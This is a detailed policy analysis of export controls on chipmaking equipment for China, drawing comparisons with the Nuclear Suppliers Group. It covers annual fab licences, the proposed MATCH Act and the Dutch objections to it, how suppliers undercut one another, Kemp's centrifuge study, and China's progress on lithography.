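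BIS expected to receive about 1,000 more licence applications a year, but then introduced annual licences that cover a whole plant and limit quantities. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC said its licence removed the need for each supplier to apply separately (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*).

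The ban on expansion soon affected SK Hynix, which wanted more American tools to fill empty space at Dalian. It planned to use the income to help pay for two memory-chip plants in New York State costing about $45 billion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls held to the policy in late October, though his department had not formally refused the licence. The two sides were also negotiating a separate licence to keep Dalian running in 2027.

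By 4 December 2026, the United States had still not approved the extra tools, and SK Hynix's American subsidiary had dropped the New York project, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A weaker market for flash memory contributed to the decision. As of early December, therefore, foreign-owned fabs in China can operate on annual licences but have no assurance of new tools for growth.

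The uncertainty causes other problems. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both Korean companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools becomes less predictable. They may want to install machines while they can. The upgrades also suggest that running a fab is hard to distinguish from improving it, since a replacement machine is often better than the old one. The Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) adds that both companies are testing Chinese tools, which cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, in case the United States tightens its controls further. The exception was meant to keep allied companies supplied, but the uncertainty around it could lead them to buy from China's toolmakers.

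Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is placing heavy burdens on companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. This is a fair criticism of Washington's unpredictability but a less persuasive case for letting the Dalian plant expand, because any exception to a control on tools for China will leave some fabs there more capable.

### Which safeguards would make an exception less damaging?

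| | India's exemption | Validated end-user status | Annual licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | India's safeguarded civil facilities | Named plants | Named plants |
| Published criteria | None for other countries | For admission | A general policy of allowing operation but not expansion |
| End date | None | None | After one year |
| Who can withdraw it | All NSG members together | The United States | The United States |
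| Automatic withdrawal after a breach | No | No | No |

Published criteria would have helped most with the complaint that India got special treatment. The exemption lists what India had done, but not what Pakistan or Israel could do to qualify. Israel had suggested general criteria in 2007. Members understandably avoided them because Pakistan might one day have met them, and few governments wanted to reward it so soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. But if governments would refuse the same exception to anyone else who met its terms, those terms are not their real reason for granting it.

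Toolmaking states could publish the terms that a fab in China must meet on ownership, products, electronic logs and inspections, and let any company apply. They should also publish the grounds for withdrawing approval. The Korean companies lost their status without being accused of a breach, so they learned that good conduct would not protect their access.

India's exemption has no end date, so one friendly supplier can block its repeal. If it had expired after five years unless the members renewed it, one opponent could have ended it. New Zealand might then have had more influence in 2013 than it had in 2008, but India would have hesitated to buy a reactor that needs fuel for sixty years. A sensible compromise would let the permission for new sales expire but allow suppliers to keep fuelling existing plants.

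The same distinction would suit fabs. A one-year term is too short for a company planning a plant that takes several years to build and equip. A term of three to five years for new tools, with longer assurances of parts and maintenance, would let governments reconsider regularly without threatening to shut a working fab every year.

Automatic withdrawal works best when everyone can see the breach. Seismometers around the world can detect an underground nuclear test, so the six governments had chosen an unusually good trigger. Using AI chips "dangerously" would be a poor one, because governments would argue about whether it had happened. It would be much easier to establish that a fab had refused to admit inspectors, failed to file its production figures, or removed a scanner without authorisation. New sales could stop at once after any of these breaches and resume only when the supplier governments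 agreed.

Russia and France objected to automatic withdrawal because it would have left them no say in the decision. A ninety-day suspension might be easier to accept, since it would give governments time to investigate without committing them to a permanent ban. But it would have little effect on a buyer with large reserves of reactor fuel or spare parts. For the threat to work, suppliers would have to limit those stocks from the start.

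## Could the toolmaking states agree on rules and keep to them?

A condition on buyers works only if every supplier insists on it, so the nuclear suppliers also made promises to one another. The toolmaking states could fairly quickly copy the simplest promise, which is to report the sales they refuse. They are much further from agreeing on which sales to refuse. In late 2026 the Dutch and American governments were openly arguing about sales to China.

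### What nuclear suppliers owe one another

When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to export a dual-use item, it sends the others a denial notification. Under a procedure the group adopted in 1992, they must then consult that member before approving the same sale, but they can still approve it after hearing the reasons for the refusal.

Under paragraph 16 of the trigger-list guidelines, members should also consult promptly when a buyer appears to have broken its promises, for example by testing a nuclear device. They should establish what happened and try to agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with that buyer. In the meantime, no supplier should act in a way that would undermine measures the others might take, so if one government suspends a contract, another should not take it over.

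Each of the 48 member governments, including Russia and China, can veto a change to the guidelines. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents and keeps the records, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the public website. The chair usually changes every year.

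This informality made it easier for reluctant governments such as France to take part, and it spares members from ratifying each change. It also means nobody can enforce the promises, so when China sold Pakistan more reactors, the other members could only object.

A government that wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group should be able to supply listed goods or have them pass through its territory. It should also follow the guidelines, have export controls in law, and comply with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. A government that doesn't join can still declare that it will follow the guidelines, but it gains no rights, and the group does not check whether it complies.

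### Why suppliers undercut one another

A small example shows why suppliers need such promises. Suppose countries A and B each have a company that makes the same kind of etcher, and one buyer wants one machine. The sale is worth 10 to the seller's country. The buyer's use of the machine will do 8 worth of harm to each country, whoever sold it. If both companies offer the machine, each has an even chance of winning the order, so each country's expected gain from the sale is 5.

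| | B refuses | B offers the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: 2 |
| **A offers the machine** | A: 2, B: −8 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If A refuses to sell the machine, B gains 2 by offering it and nothing by refusing. If A offers it, B loses 3 by offering it too and 8 by refusing. B therefore does better to offer the machine whatever A does, and the same is true of A. Both offer it and lose 3 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had refused.

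A denial notification gives each government information, though it does not change these payoffs. If B mistook the buyer for an ordinary chipmaker and saw no harm in the sale, A's notice can correct that mistake.

The duty to consult also means A learns of B's plans before the sale. Suppose both countries expect a similar order next year, and A will compete for it if B undercuts A now. If B sells, it gains 2 this year and loses 3 next year, so it does better to refuse if it cares more than two-thirds as much about next year's result as about this year's. Without the duty to consult, A might never hear of the sale, and B would have little reason to fear a response.

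Notices are much less effective when governments disagree about the danger. If B thinks the harm to itself from the machine will be only 1, it will want to sell even after hearing A's reasons. Competitors can also misuse notices to find customers who are looking for a new supplier. In 1978, Britain left the Soviet Union out of its warnings about Pakistan's inverters partly for this reason.

Notices of refused sales would help toolmaking states most with tools that have several makers, such as etchers, and least with EUV scanners, which only ASML makes. The governments would need to define "the same sale" broadly, because an etcher from Tokyo Electron is never identical to one from Lam Research. A notice should therefore cover any machine that could do the same job in the fab. It should also name the plant and the buyer's known affiliates, because the buyer could otherwise apply again through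 another company.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement has not been enough

The toolmaking states already belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider export control group set up in 1996 whose 42 members include Russia but not China. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for tighter controls on China, Russia has vetoed updates to the group's control list since 2022, keeping new controls on emerging technologies off it. The group's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how often Russia was the only objector.

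The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia has the same veto in the NSG, and that group still agreed on changes to its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Russia sells reactors and does not want more countries to have nuclear weapons, so it shares the NSG's basic aim. With chips, other Wassenaar members are trying to stop Russia, among others, from buying, so it has little reason to help them write a longer list.

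Wassenaar's purpose also fits AI chips poorly. The arrangement aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of military power, and its founding document says it is not directed against any state. A fab that makes AI chips for a commercial developer does not clearly fall within that purpose. Wassenaar's rules on undercutting are also weaker. If a member approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use goods that another member refused, it must report the sale, but it has up to 60 days after the approval to do so.

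Wassenaar members can impose stricter controls than the list requires, and the United States has done this extensively. So Wassenaar doesn't prevent the toolmaking states from acting, but they have to coordinate outside it.

### How three governments aligned their controls in 2023

The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, before the Netherlands and Japan agreed to do the same. American companies lost sales while Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. In late January 2023, the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Each then wrote its own rules, and the Japanese and Dutch rules were in force by September.

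The three governments thus put broadly similar controls into force within a year of the first American restrictions, without a treaty or a new organisation. But Just Security reports that Chinese companies used the time to stockpile older immersion scanners, which the Netherlands did not bring under its own licensing until September 2024, and then used them to make more advanced chips. The commentary describes these scanners as unlicensed until then, which is slightly too strong because the United States had claimed authority over some shipments to advanced Chinese fabs since late 2023.

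A standing group could narrow this gap by requiring licences from the day it announced a new control, even if settling the exact limits took months. In the meantime, the Dutch government could use its existing power over individual sales to cover the largest orders.

Because the understanding is secret, parliaments and companies cannot tell what each government promised, so they cannot tell whether a government has broken its promise. The nuclear suppliers avoided this problem by publishing their guidelines.

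### What the MATCH Act would require

Some members of the US Congress want to replace this voluntary coordination with a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, on 2 April. Senators Ricketts, Kim, Risch and Schumer introduced the Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

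The House bill would end sales of all immersion DUV scanners, regardless of their performance, to China and a few other "countries of concern", including Russia and Iran. Existing controls restrict this trade only in part (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The bill also names tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and the deposition and etching of through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory.

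The bill would apply tighter rules to particular Chinese companies, including Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. Foreign companies could not sell them equipment or parts that fall under American jurisdiction, or service what they already have. Under the bill, servicing includes remote advice, software updates and training. Existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate, such as the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, would be exempt.

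American officials would have 60 days after the bill became law to list the equipment and fabs it covers. Allies that make such equipment would have 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect. Officials could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply. After that, the United States would have to apply its own controls to equipment from any ally that had not complied.

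It could do this in two ways. The first is to claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine because of its American content. The bill sets the minimum content at zero, so a single controlled American part would be enough. The bill also covers machines made with American technology, and machines that contain a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American tools or software. An immersion scanner would almost certainly qualify. The second way is to restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with American parts. This could work even if the Dutch government refused to cooperate, because ASML depends on light sources from San Diego.

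Baumgartner offered a softer version of the bill at the House committee's meeting in April (US House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

| | Bill as introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications for listed tools | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
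| Servicing at restricted Chinese fabs | Refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the revised bill would still restrict immersion scanners throughout China. Both versions also cover other equipment if no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This resembles the NSG's test of whether an item is "controllable". In the original bill, the condition depends on Chinese capabilities on the day the bill becomes law. The revised bill sets no date, so officials could presumably remove a tool from the controls once Chinese companies had learned to make it.

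Under the bill, American officials could lift their controls if an ally later adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. This gives allies a clear way out of American jurisdiction, but the bill sets no condition that Chinese fabs could meet to regain access.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). By late November Congress was negotiating whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence policy bill, which lawmakers aim to pass before the end of the year. News reports at the time still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, not 240.

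The latest reports differ on the MATCH Act's prospects. The Dutch technology news site IO+ reports in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the bill too broad and thinks it could slip to 2027. In IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, says that export control legislation from several colleagues, including Ricketts, was already "baked into" the Senate's defence bill, but his quoted remarks do not name the MATCH Act. As of 8 December 2026 Congress had not passed the act. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

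### The Dutch objections

The Dutch foreign ministry rejected the bill in November. Its spokesperson argued that each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He promised to ask the United States not to enforce it if it passed, and said, "We will not simply be told what to do" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

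The Dutch government prefers to decide on sales case by case. It fears that a blanket ban would harm European industry and lead China to develop its own equipment faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argues that a ban would speed up China's development, though his company would profit from looser rules.

ASML could lose billions of euros in revenue. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 at 33 percent, or about €10.8 billion. Dassen estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or €4.6–4.9 billion at the 2025 level. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The site's December article puts China's share at only about a fifth, without naming a period, so the 2025 figures may overstate what ASML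 would lose now.

ASML could also be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial. If ASML refused to service a restricted fab, as American rules require, it might violate Chinese law.

### The American case

Supporters of the bill argue that the present rules punish American toolmakers without keeping the equipment from China. The Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group, complains in its *STATEMENT* that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools where American companies cannot. Representative John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, promises "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. The complaint is partly right. The Dutch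 and Japanese governments have their own controls, but American rules on particular Chinese buyers and on servicing go further.

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, claimed that without these machines China "can't make their own chips". This is an exaggeration, since Chinese fabs already have many immersion scanners and make some AI chips with them. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take years to affect them fully. The same article estimates that yields at Chinese fabs (the share of chips that work) would fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining the machines. It does not explain the basis for this estimate, but if it is roughly right, the servicing rules matter more than the sales ban in the short run.

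In answer to the sovereignty objection, Just Security notes that an ally can avoid American jurisdiction by adopting matching rules of its own. ASML would then be following Dutch rules, so China could not accuse it of obeying an American order. This would remove the legal conflict, but China could still retaliate against the Netherlands through trade. The Netherlands would also not be choosing freely if it adopted the rules because another government had set it a deadline.

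The American government can also be accused of inconsistency because, as critics of the bill note, Nvidia still sells some advanced AI chips to China. A Dutch minister can fairly ask why ASML should give up customers to limit China's AI chips while an American company supplies such chips directly.

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports the American view that slow, uneven alignment gives buyers time to stock up. But the Dutch have a good argument against coercion. The United States can force ASML to stop selling, but it also needs Dutch officials to investigate front companies, share intelligence and inspect scanners over many years, and they may do this badly if their government feels coerced.

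### Who should belong to a toolmakers' group?

Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0", named after the Cold War committee, whose members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would cover chipmaking tools first and the rest of the supply chain later. Another bill that the House committee advanced in April, the STRIDE Act, would direct the State Department to seek shared objectives with allies on export controls. These would also cover chemicals, design software and skilled workers.

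The Netherlands, Japan and the United States have to be members, since their companies make most of the important tools. Germany makes no complete lithography scanners, but German companies supply ASML's optics and lasers. German membership would also help to stop a Chinese toolmaker from buying similar parts for its own machines. Without Germany, the other members might control finished machines but not all of the parts.

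South Korea and Taiwan are harder to fit into such a group because they mainly buy tools. Their companies run the most advanced fabs, so they would have to admit inspectors and report output under the conditions discussed earlier. As members, they would have more reason to accept those conditions, having helped to write them, but they could also veto the terms of their own supply. The NSG has operated with a similar conflict of interest, since most of its members import nuclear goods. A toolmakers' group could limit the problem by letting the toolmaking states decide which tools need licences and requiring all members' consent only for rules on inspecting fabs.

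Six governments can reach unanimity more easily than 48, but the present dispute is mainly between two. Majority voting would not solve it, because in an informal group an outvoted Dutch government could continue to issue licences. A treaty that took this power away would be very hard to get through the Dutch parliament. The members could still agree on a minimum list and leave each government free to do more. They could also exchange denial notifications and information about suspicious orders without first settling their differences over China.

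### Could China join, as the Soviet Union did?

The Soviet Union was a founding member of the NSG, and China joined in 2004. So rivals can share a supplier group, but the conditions were favourable. The Soviet Union and the United States both already had nuclear weapons, both wanted to stop others from getting them, and the rules did not restrict either of them. A group modelled on "CoCom 2.0" would exist largely to keep equipment from China, which would have no reason to join except to block the group's decisions.

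The toolmaking states would be more likely to agree on rules and keep to them if their group supplied any buyer who accepted inspections. China already makes some etching and deposition tools, so it could meet the NSG's first membership test, the ability to supply listed goods. As its companies improve, the other toolmaking states will have more reason to want China in the group, because a Chinese toolmaker outside it could sell to any fab the members had refused. China might also prefer that other countries not build large AI systems without controls.

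But membership would give China a veto over the control list, and denial notifications would show it what the other members knew about Chinese buyers. China could instead begin by adhering without joining, as the NSG allows. It would declare that it will apply the same conditions to its exports, and the members could treat a good record as a reason to admit it later. The NSG does not verify such declarations, but a toolmakers' group would have to, because few American officials would take China's word.

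### How could members share the losses?

An agreement is more likely to last if the costs do not all fall on one country. The NSG offers no model for this because it has no common fund. In the earlier example, suppose that B puts the harm from a sale at 4 instead of 8. B would gain 6 by selling, while A would lose 8. If A paid B 7 to refuse, both would be better off by 1 than if the sale went ahead. If B put the harm at only 1, it would gain 9 by selling, which is more than A would lose, so no payment could satisfy both countries.

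Direct payments have drawbacks. A company could exaggerate the sales it had lost, a government could threaten to approve a sale just to be paid for refusing it, and few American politicians would vote to send money to ASML.

Trade terms are a more realistic form of compensation. Just Security describes an agreement that gives Taiwan better access to the American market and in return requires it to write the American rule on foreign-made goods into its own export law. The United States has also used threats, as in a 1951 law that allowed it to cut off aid to countries that exported controlled goods to the Soviet bloc. The Netherlands doesn't depend on American aid today, so the MATCH Act instead threatens ASML, the country's most valuable company.

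Other buyers could make up part of the loss. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan compete with Chinese companies for ASML's DUV machines, so they would buy some of the machines that China no longer could. They would replace less of the lost servicing income, because it comes from machines already in Chinese fabs. Members could therefore start by restricting servicing only at a few advanced plants, which would also be closer to the case-by-case approach that the Dutch prefer.

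Finally, members could promise not to profit from retaliation against another member, much as nuclear suppliers are supposed to avoid undermining one another after a violation. If China punished the Netherlands by moving its orders for immersion scanners to Nikon, Japan would refuse licences for the extra machines. Nikon would give up only sales it had not expected, and the Dutch government could tell its parliament that ASML's main competitor would not gain from Dutch restraint.

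## Can a country that is refused build its own equipment?

The Dutch and American governments disagree partly because they expect different things to happen if nobody sells China lithography machines. China may have to go without, or it may learn to make them. Refusing to sell uranium enrichment equipment did not stop capable governments from building centrifuges, but China has found lithography much harder. In 2026, seven years after the Netherlands blocked EUV sales, China had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made any chips.

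### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that supply controls can no longer prevent countries from making centrifuges. Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control.

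He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries and worked out what the machine requires. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Declassified American and British government studies supported his conclusion.

Fourteen of the countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp thought that many or most developing countries could by then assemble similar resources. The centrifuge had stayed the same while countries' engineering improved, so the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could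 build it, and it would fit in a school cafeteria. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million, less than a tenth of the price of a typical EUV scanner.

Kemp wanted to keep the controls because he thought they still held back better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and hindered governments that ran research badly. Libya was his clearest example, and Iraq a possible one. But he also wanted governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek nuclear weapons. Several countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

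The study is good evidence about what a competent government can do once it decides to try. It is weaker evidence about governments that never tried, because Kemp chose his cases from countries that had programmes. If the prospect of years of refusals deterred some governments, his cases would not include them. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, welcomed the article but noted that American specialists had argued over supply and demand since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle the matter.

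### What Pakistan gained from Urenco's designs

In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, U.S. officials began working with Western European allies to place new centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. The secrecy failed in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering subcontractor to Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

The theft may have slowed Pakistan down. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, writes that Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, and that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also did not explain why the designers chose particular materials or tolerances. Engineers call such knowledge tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down.

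The design was also difficult. A spinning rotor bends and shakes at certain speeds. A short rotor can stay below the lowest of these speeds. A longer one enriches more uranium but has to pass through them as it speeds up, so Urenco's designers had joined several tubes with flexible bellows. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler, short machine in favour of Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves.

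Export controls do not explain most of those four extra years. Pakistan chose a hard design and lacked the industry to make it, so it had to buy parts abroad, including the inverters. Controls could slow only those purchases. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's claim that controls caused a two-year delay is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured the delay independently.

Khan's customers had similar trouble. Iran recognised that the centrifuge design was poor but did not test a new one until 2009, and Libya never got a working programme. Because all the customers used the same parts, investigators knew what to look for. American and British intelligence had discovered the shipments to Libya by 2000. North Korea did better by choosing a later Pakistani design and quickly making the parts itself, probably by 2009.

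Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation. That seems generous, since Pakistan got its bomb and North Korea got a second source of weapons material. But his evidence is compatible with Kemp's. Export controls do little to stop a well-run programme that makes a simple machine at home, but they can delay a badly run one that depends on imports by years.

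A refused country that learns to build its own equipment can also end the delay for others by supplying them. Braun and Chyba argue that trade in nuclear technology among developing states, which they call second-tier proliferation, is a serious challenge to supply controls. Once Pakistan had working centrifuges, countries that Western suppliers refused had another possible supplier.

### Printing advanced chips on older machines

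China can't buy EUV machines, but it has a large stock of immersion DUV scanners from ASML. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024. The American Enterprise Institute, which wants tighter controls, puts the whole fleet at several hundred. China's best-known advanced chips were made on these machines, not on Chinese scanners, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* stresses.

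To pack lines more closely than an immersion scanner can in one pass, a fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. It can repeat this to fit in more lines. Another method uses a single exposure. The fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line, which leaves two narrower lines where there was one.

A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV needs two to four passes for each of the dozen or so most critical ones. Four passes for each of twelve steps means 36 extra passes. If each extra pass spoiled just 2 percent of the dies, fewer than half would survive all 36 (0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.48).

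The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 percent. Both figures can be right only if the first is a cost per wafer. At a 20 percent yield, each working die would then cost more than four times as much as one from a fab with EUV and the 60 percent yield assumed earlier. A company that had to make a profit would probably give up, but Huawei has kept buying from SMIC.

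The number of AI chips the stockpile can make is less certain. The institute estimates that Chinese companies bought almost 90 immersion scanners in 2024, and that each could make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year. It thinks those 90 machines could sustain several million wafers at 7 nanometres. But if all 116 passes for each wafer ran on immersion scanners, the machines could process at most about 1.9 million wafers a year, even if they ran without a break and did nothing else.

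Huawei needs far fewer immersion scanners. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies for AI chips. At 60 dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield, that takes about 133,000 wafers, which 13 immersion scanners could print at half their maximum speed. So a shortage of scanners is probably not limiting Huawei today. Yield, memory and other equipment seem more likely constraints, and a ban on new immersion scanners would not reduce its output soon.

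### Etchers first, scanners later

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in the kinds of equipment that several companies already sell. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives figures from China's semiconductor industry association for the share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic suppliers in 2025.

| Equipment | Domestic share of purchases |
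|---|---|
| All types | 35 percent, up from about 10 percent three years earlier |
| Etching and deposition | More than 40 percent |
| Measurement | 25 percent |
| Lithography | 18 percent, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Naura, which sells etching and deposition tools, was the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA. The memory maker YMTC once got about half its equipment from American companies and is now moving to fabs equipped mainly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

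These shares do not measure how many of the tools work in the hardest steps of an advanced process. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC, who are well placed to know, called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

In July 2026 news broke that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV scanners. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, describes this as mass production, but the plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships roughly 130 a year. An earlier Chinese prototype, from one of the teams Aishengna absorbed, resembled a machine ASML introduced in 2008. Many important parts still come from Japan, and delays at suppliers have limited output, so the Japanese government could probably slow the project.

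### A prototype and a production machine

China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the article was published. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

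The team avoided Khan's problem with tacit knowledge by recruiting former ASML engineers, some of whom work there under false names. Reuters' sources say that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Black-box supply offers little protection against such recruitment. Like Pakistan's program, the project depends on foreign parts. Its engineers salvage components from old ASML machines, buy others second-hand through intermediaries, and use restricted parts from Nikon and Canon.

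Optics are the main weakness, since the team has struggled to match the mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML. The light is also too weak. According to Tom's Hardware's August overview, one Chinese research group had reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver around 600. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a startup showed a source with mostly Chinese components in October 2026, but it produced only 15 watts.

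A machine that can produce EUV light, or even a few chips, is still a long way from volume production. A fab needs a machine that prints thousands of wafers accurately, quickly and without frequent breakdowns. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not use its EUV machines to make commercial chips until 2019. ASML's engineers spent much of that time working with chipmakers to improve the machines, using real wafers.

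The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this history to estimate when China might reach large-scale commercial use. In one method, it added the time the global industry needed to the date China's efforts began. In the other, it found the old ASML machine most like China's latest prototype and added the years ASML needed to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use.

| Machine | Method | Starting date in China | Years needed | Forecast |
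|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, for 7-nanometre chips | Industry history | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV, for 7-nanometre chips | Similar machine | 2025 | 8–11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5-nanometre chips | Industry history | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, for 5-nanometre chips | Similar machine | 2025 | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |

All four rows depend almost entirely on one company's experience, so the ranges are too narrow to take literally. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the light source before settling on tin. China also has more state money behind it, and it has AI systems to help with software and simulation. On the other hand, the second method for EUV treats the Shenzhen prototype as equal to demonstration machines that ASML had already shipped to users, which overstates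 the prototype's progress.

Other forecasts disagree less than they seem to. The bank UBS, whose estimates TrendForce reports, expects volume production of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years, while the AI Futures Project uses a stricter test, commercial use at 7 nanometres. They roughly agree on EUV, since UBS thinks a Chinese machine is unlikely within a decade. Patel's prediction of some Chinese EUV machines by 2030 is also consistent with this if those machines are not ready for commercial use, which was true of ASML's own EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

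Kemp's argument therefore doesn't apply well to lithography. The proliferators he describes needed only a 1960s machine, because the uranium needed for a bomb had not changed. An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components from about 5,100 suppliers, and by the time China can copy today's scanners, the leading chipmakers will have better ones.

### Did the controls buy time or create competitors?

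Supporters say the controls have held China back for years. Critics reply that the controls have pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic tools, and that the suppliers will eventually lose sales and influence as a result. China's policy of self-sufficiency is older than the controls. SMEE, China's oldest scanner company, began in 2002 with state backing, and the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 already included EUV.

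There is a good case that refusing to sell equipment to a country delays its progress. Without the Dutch refusal, Chinese chipmakers would very likely have bought EUV machines from 2019 onwards, as their competitors did. Three people whom Reuters interviewed about the secret projects, two of them familiar with the EUV work, said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips, and they had little obvious reason to exaggerate the effect.

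But the controls also gave Chinese toolmakers willing customers, which two decades of industrial policy had not. SMEE sold almost none of its 90-nanometre scanners. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "dared" to switch such a machine on in its fab. While Chinese fabs could buy from ASML, they had good reason to avoid worse machines, and the toolmakers could not improve without testing their products in real production. The domestic share rose from about 10 to 35 percent in the three years after the American restrictions of October 2022.

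That timing does not prove that the controls caused the rise. Over the same period the government set targets for domestic equipment and put more money into the industry, and new fabs must now buy at least half their equipment at home. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Export rules and Chinese substitution could explain the fall, but so could the stockpile and rapid growth in orders from elsewhere.

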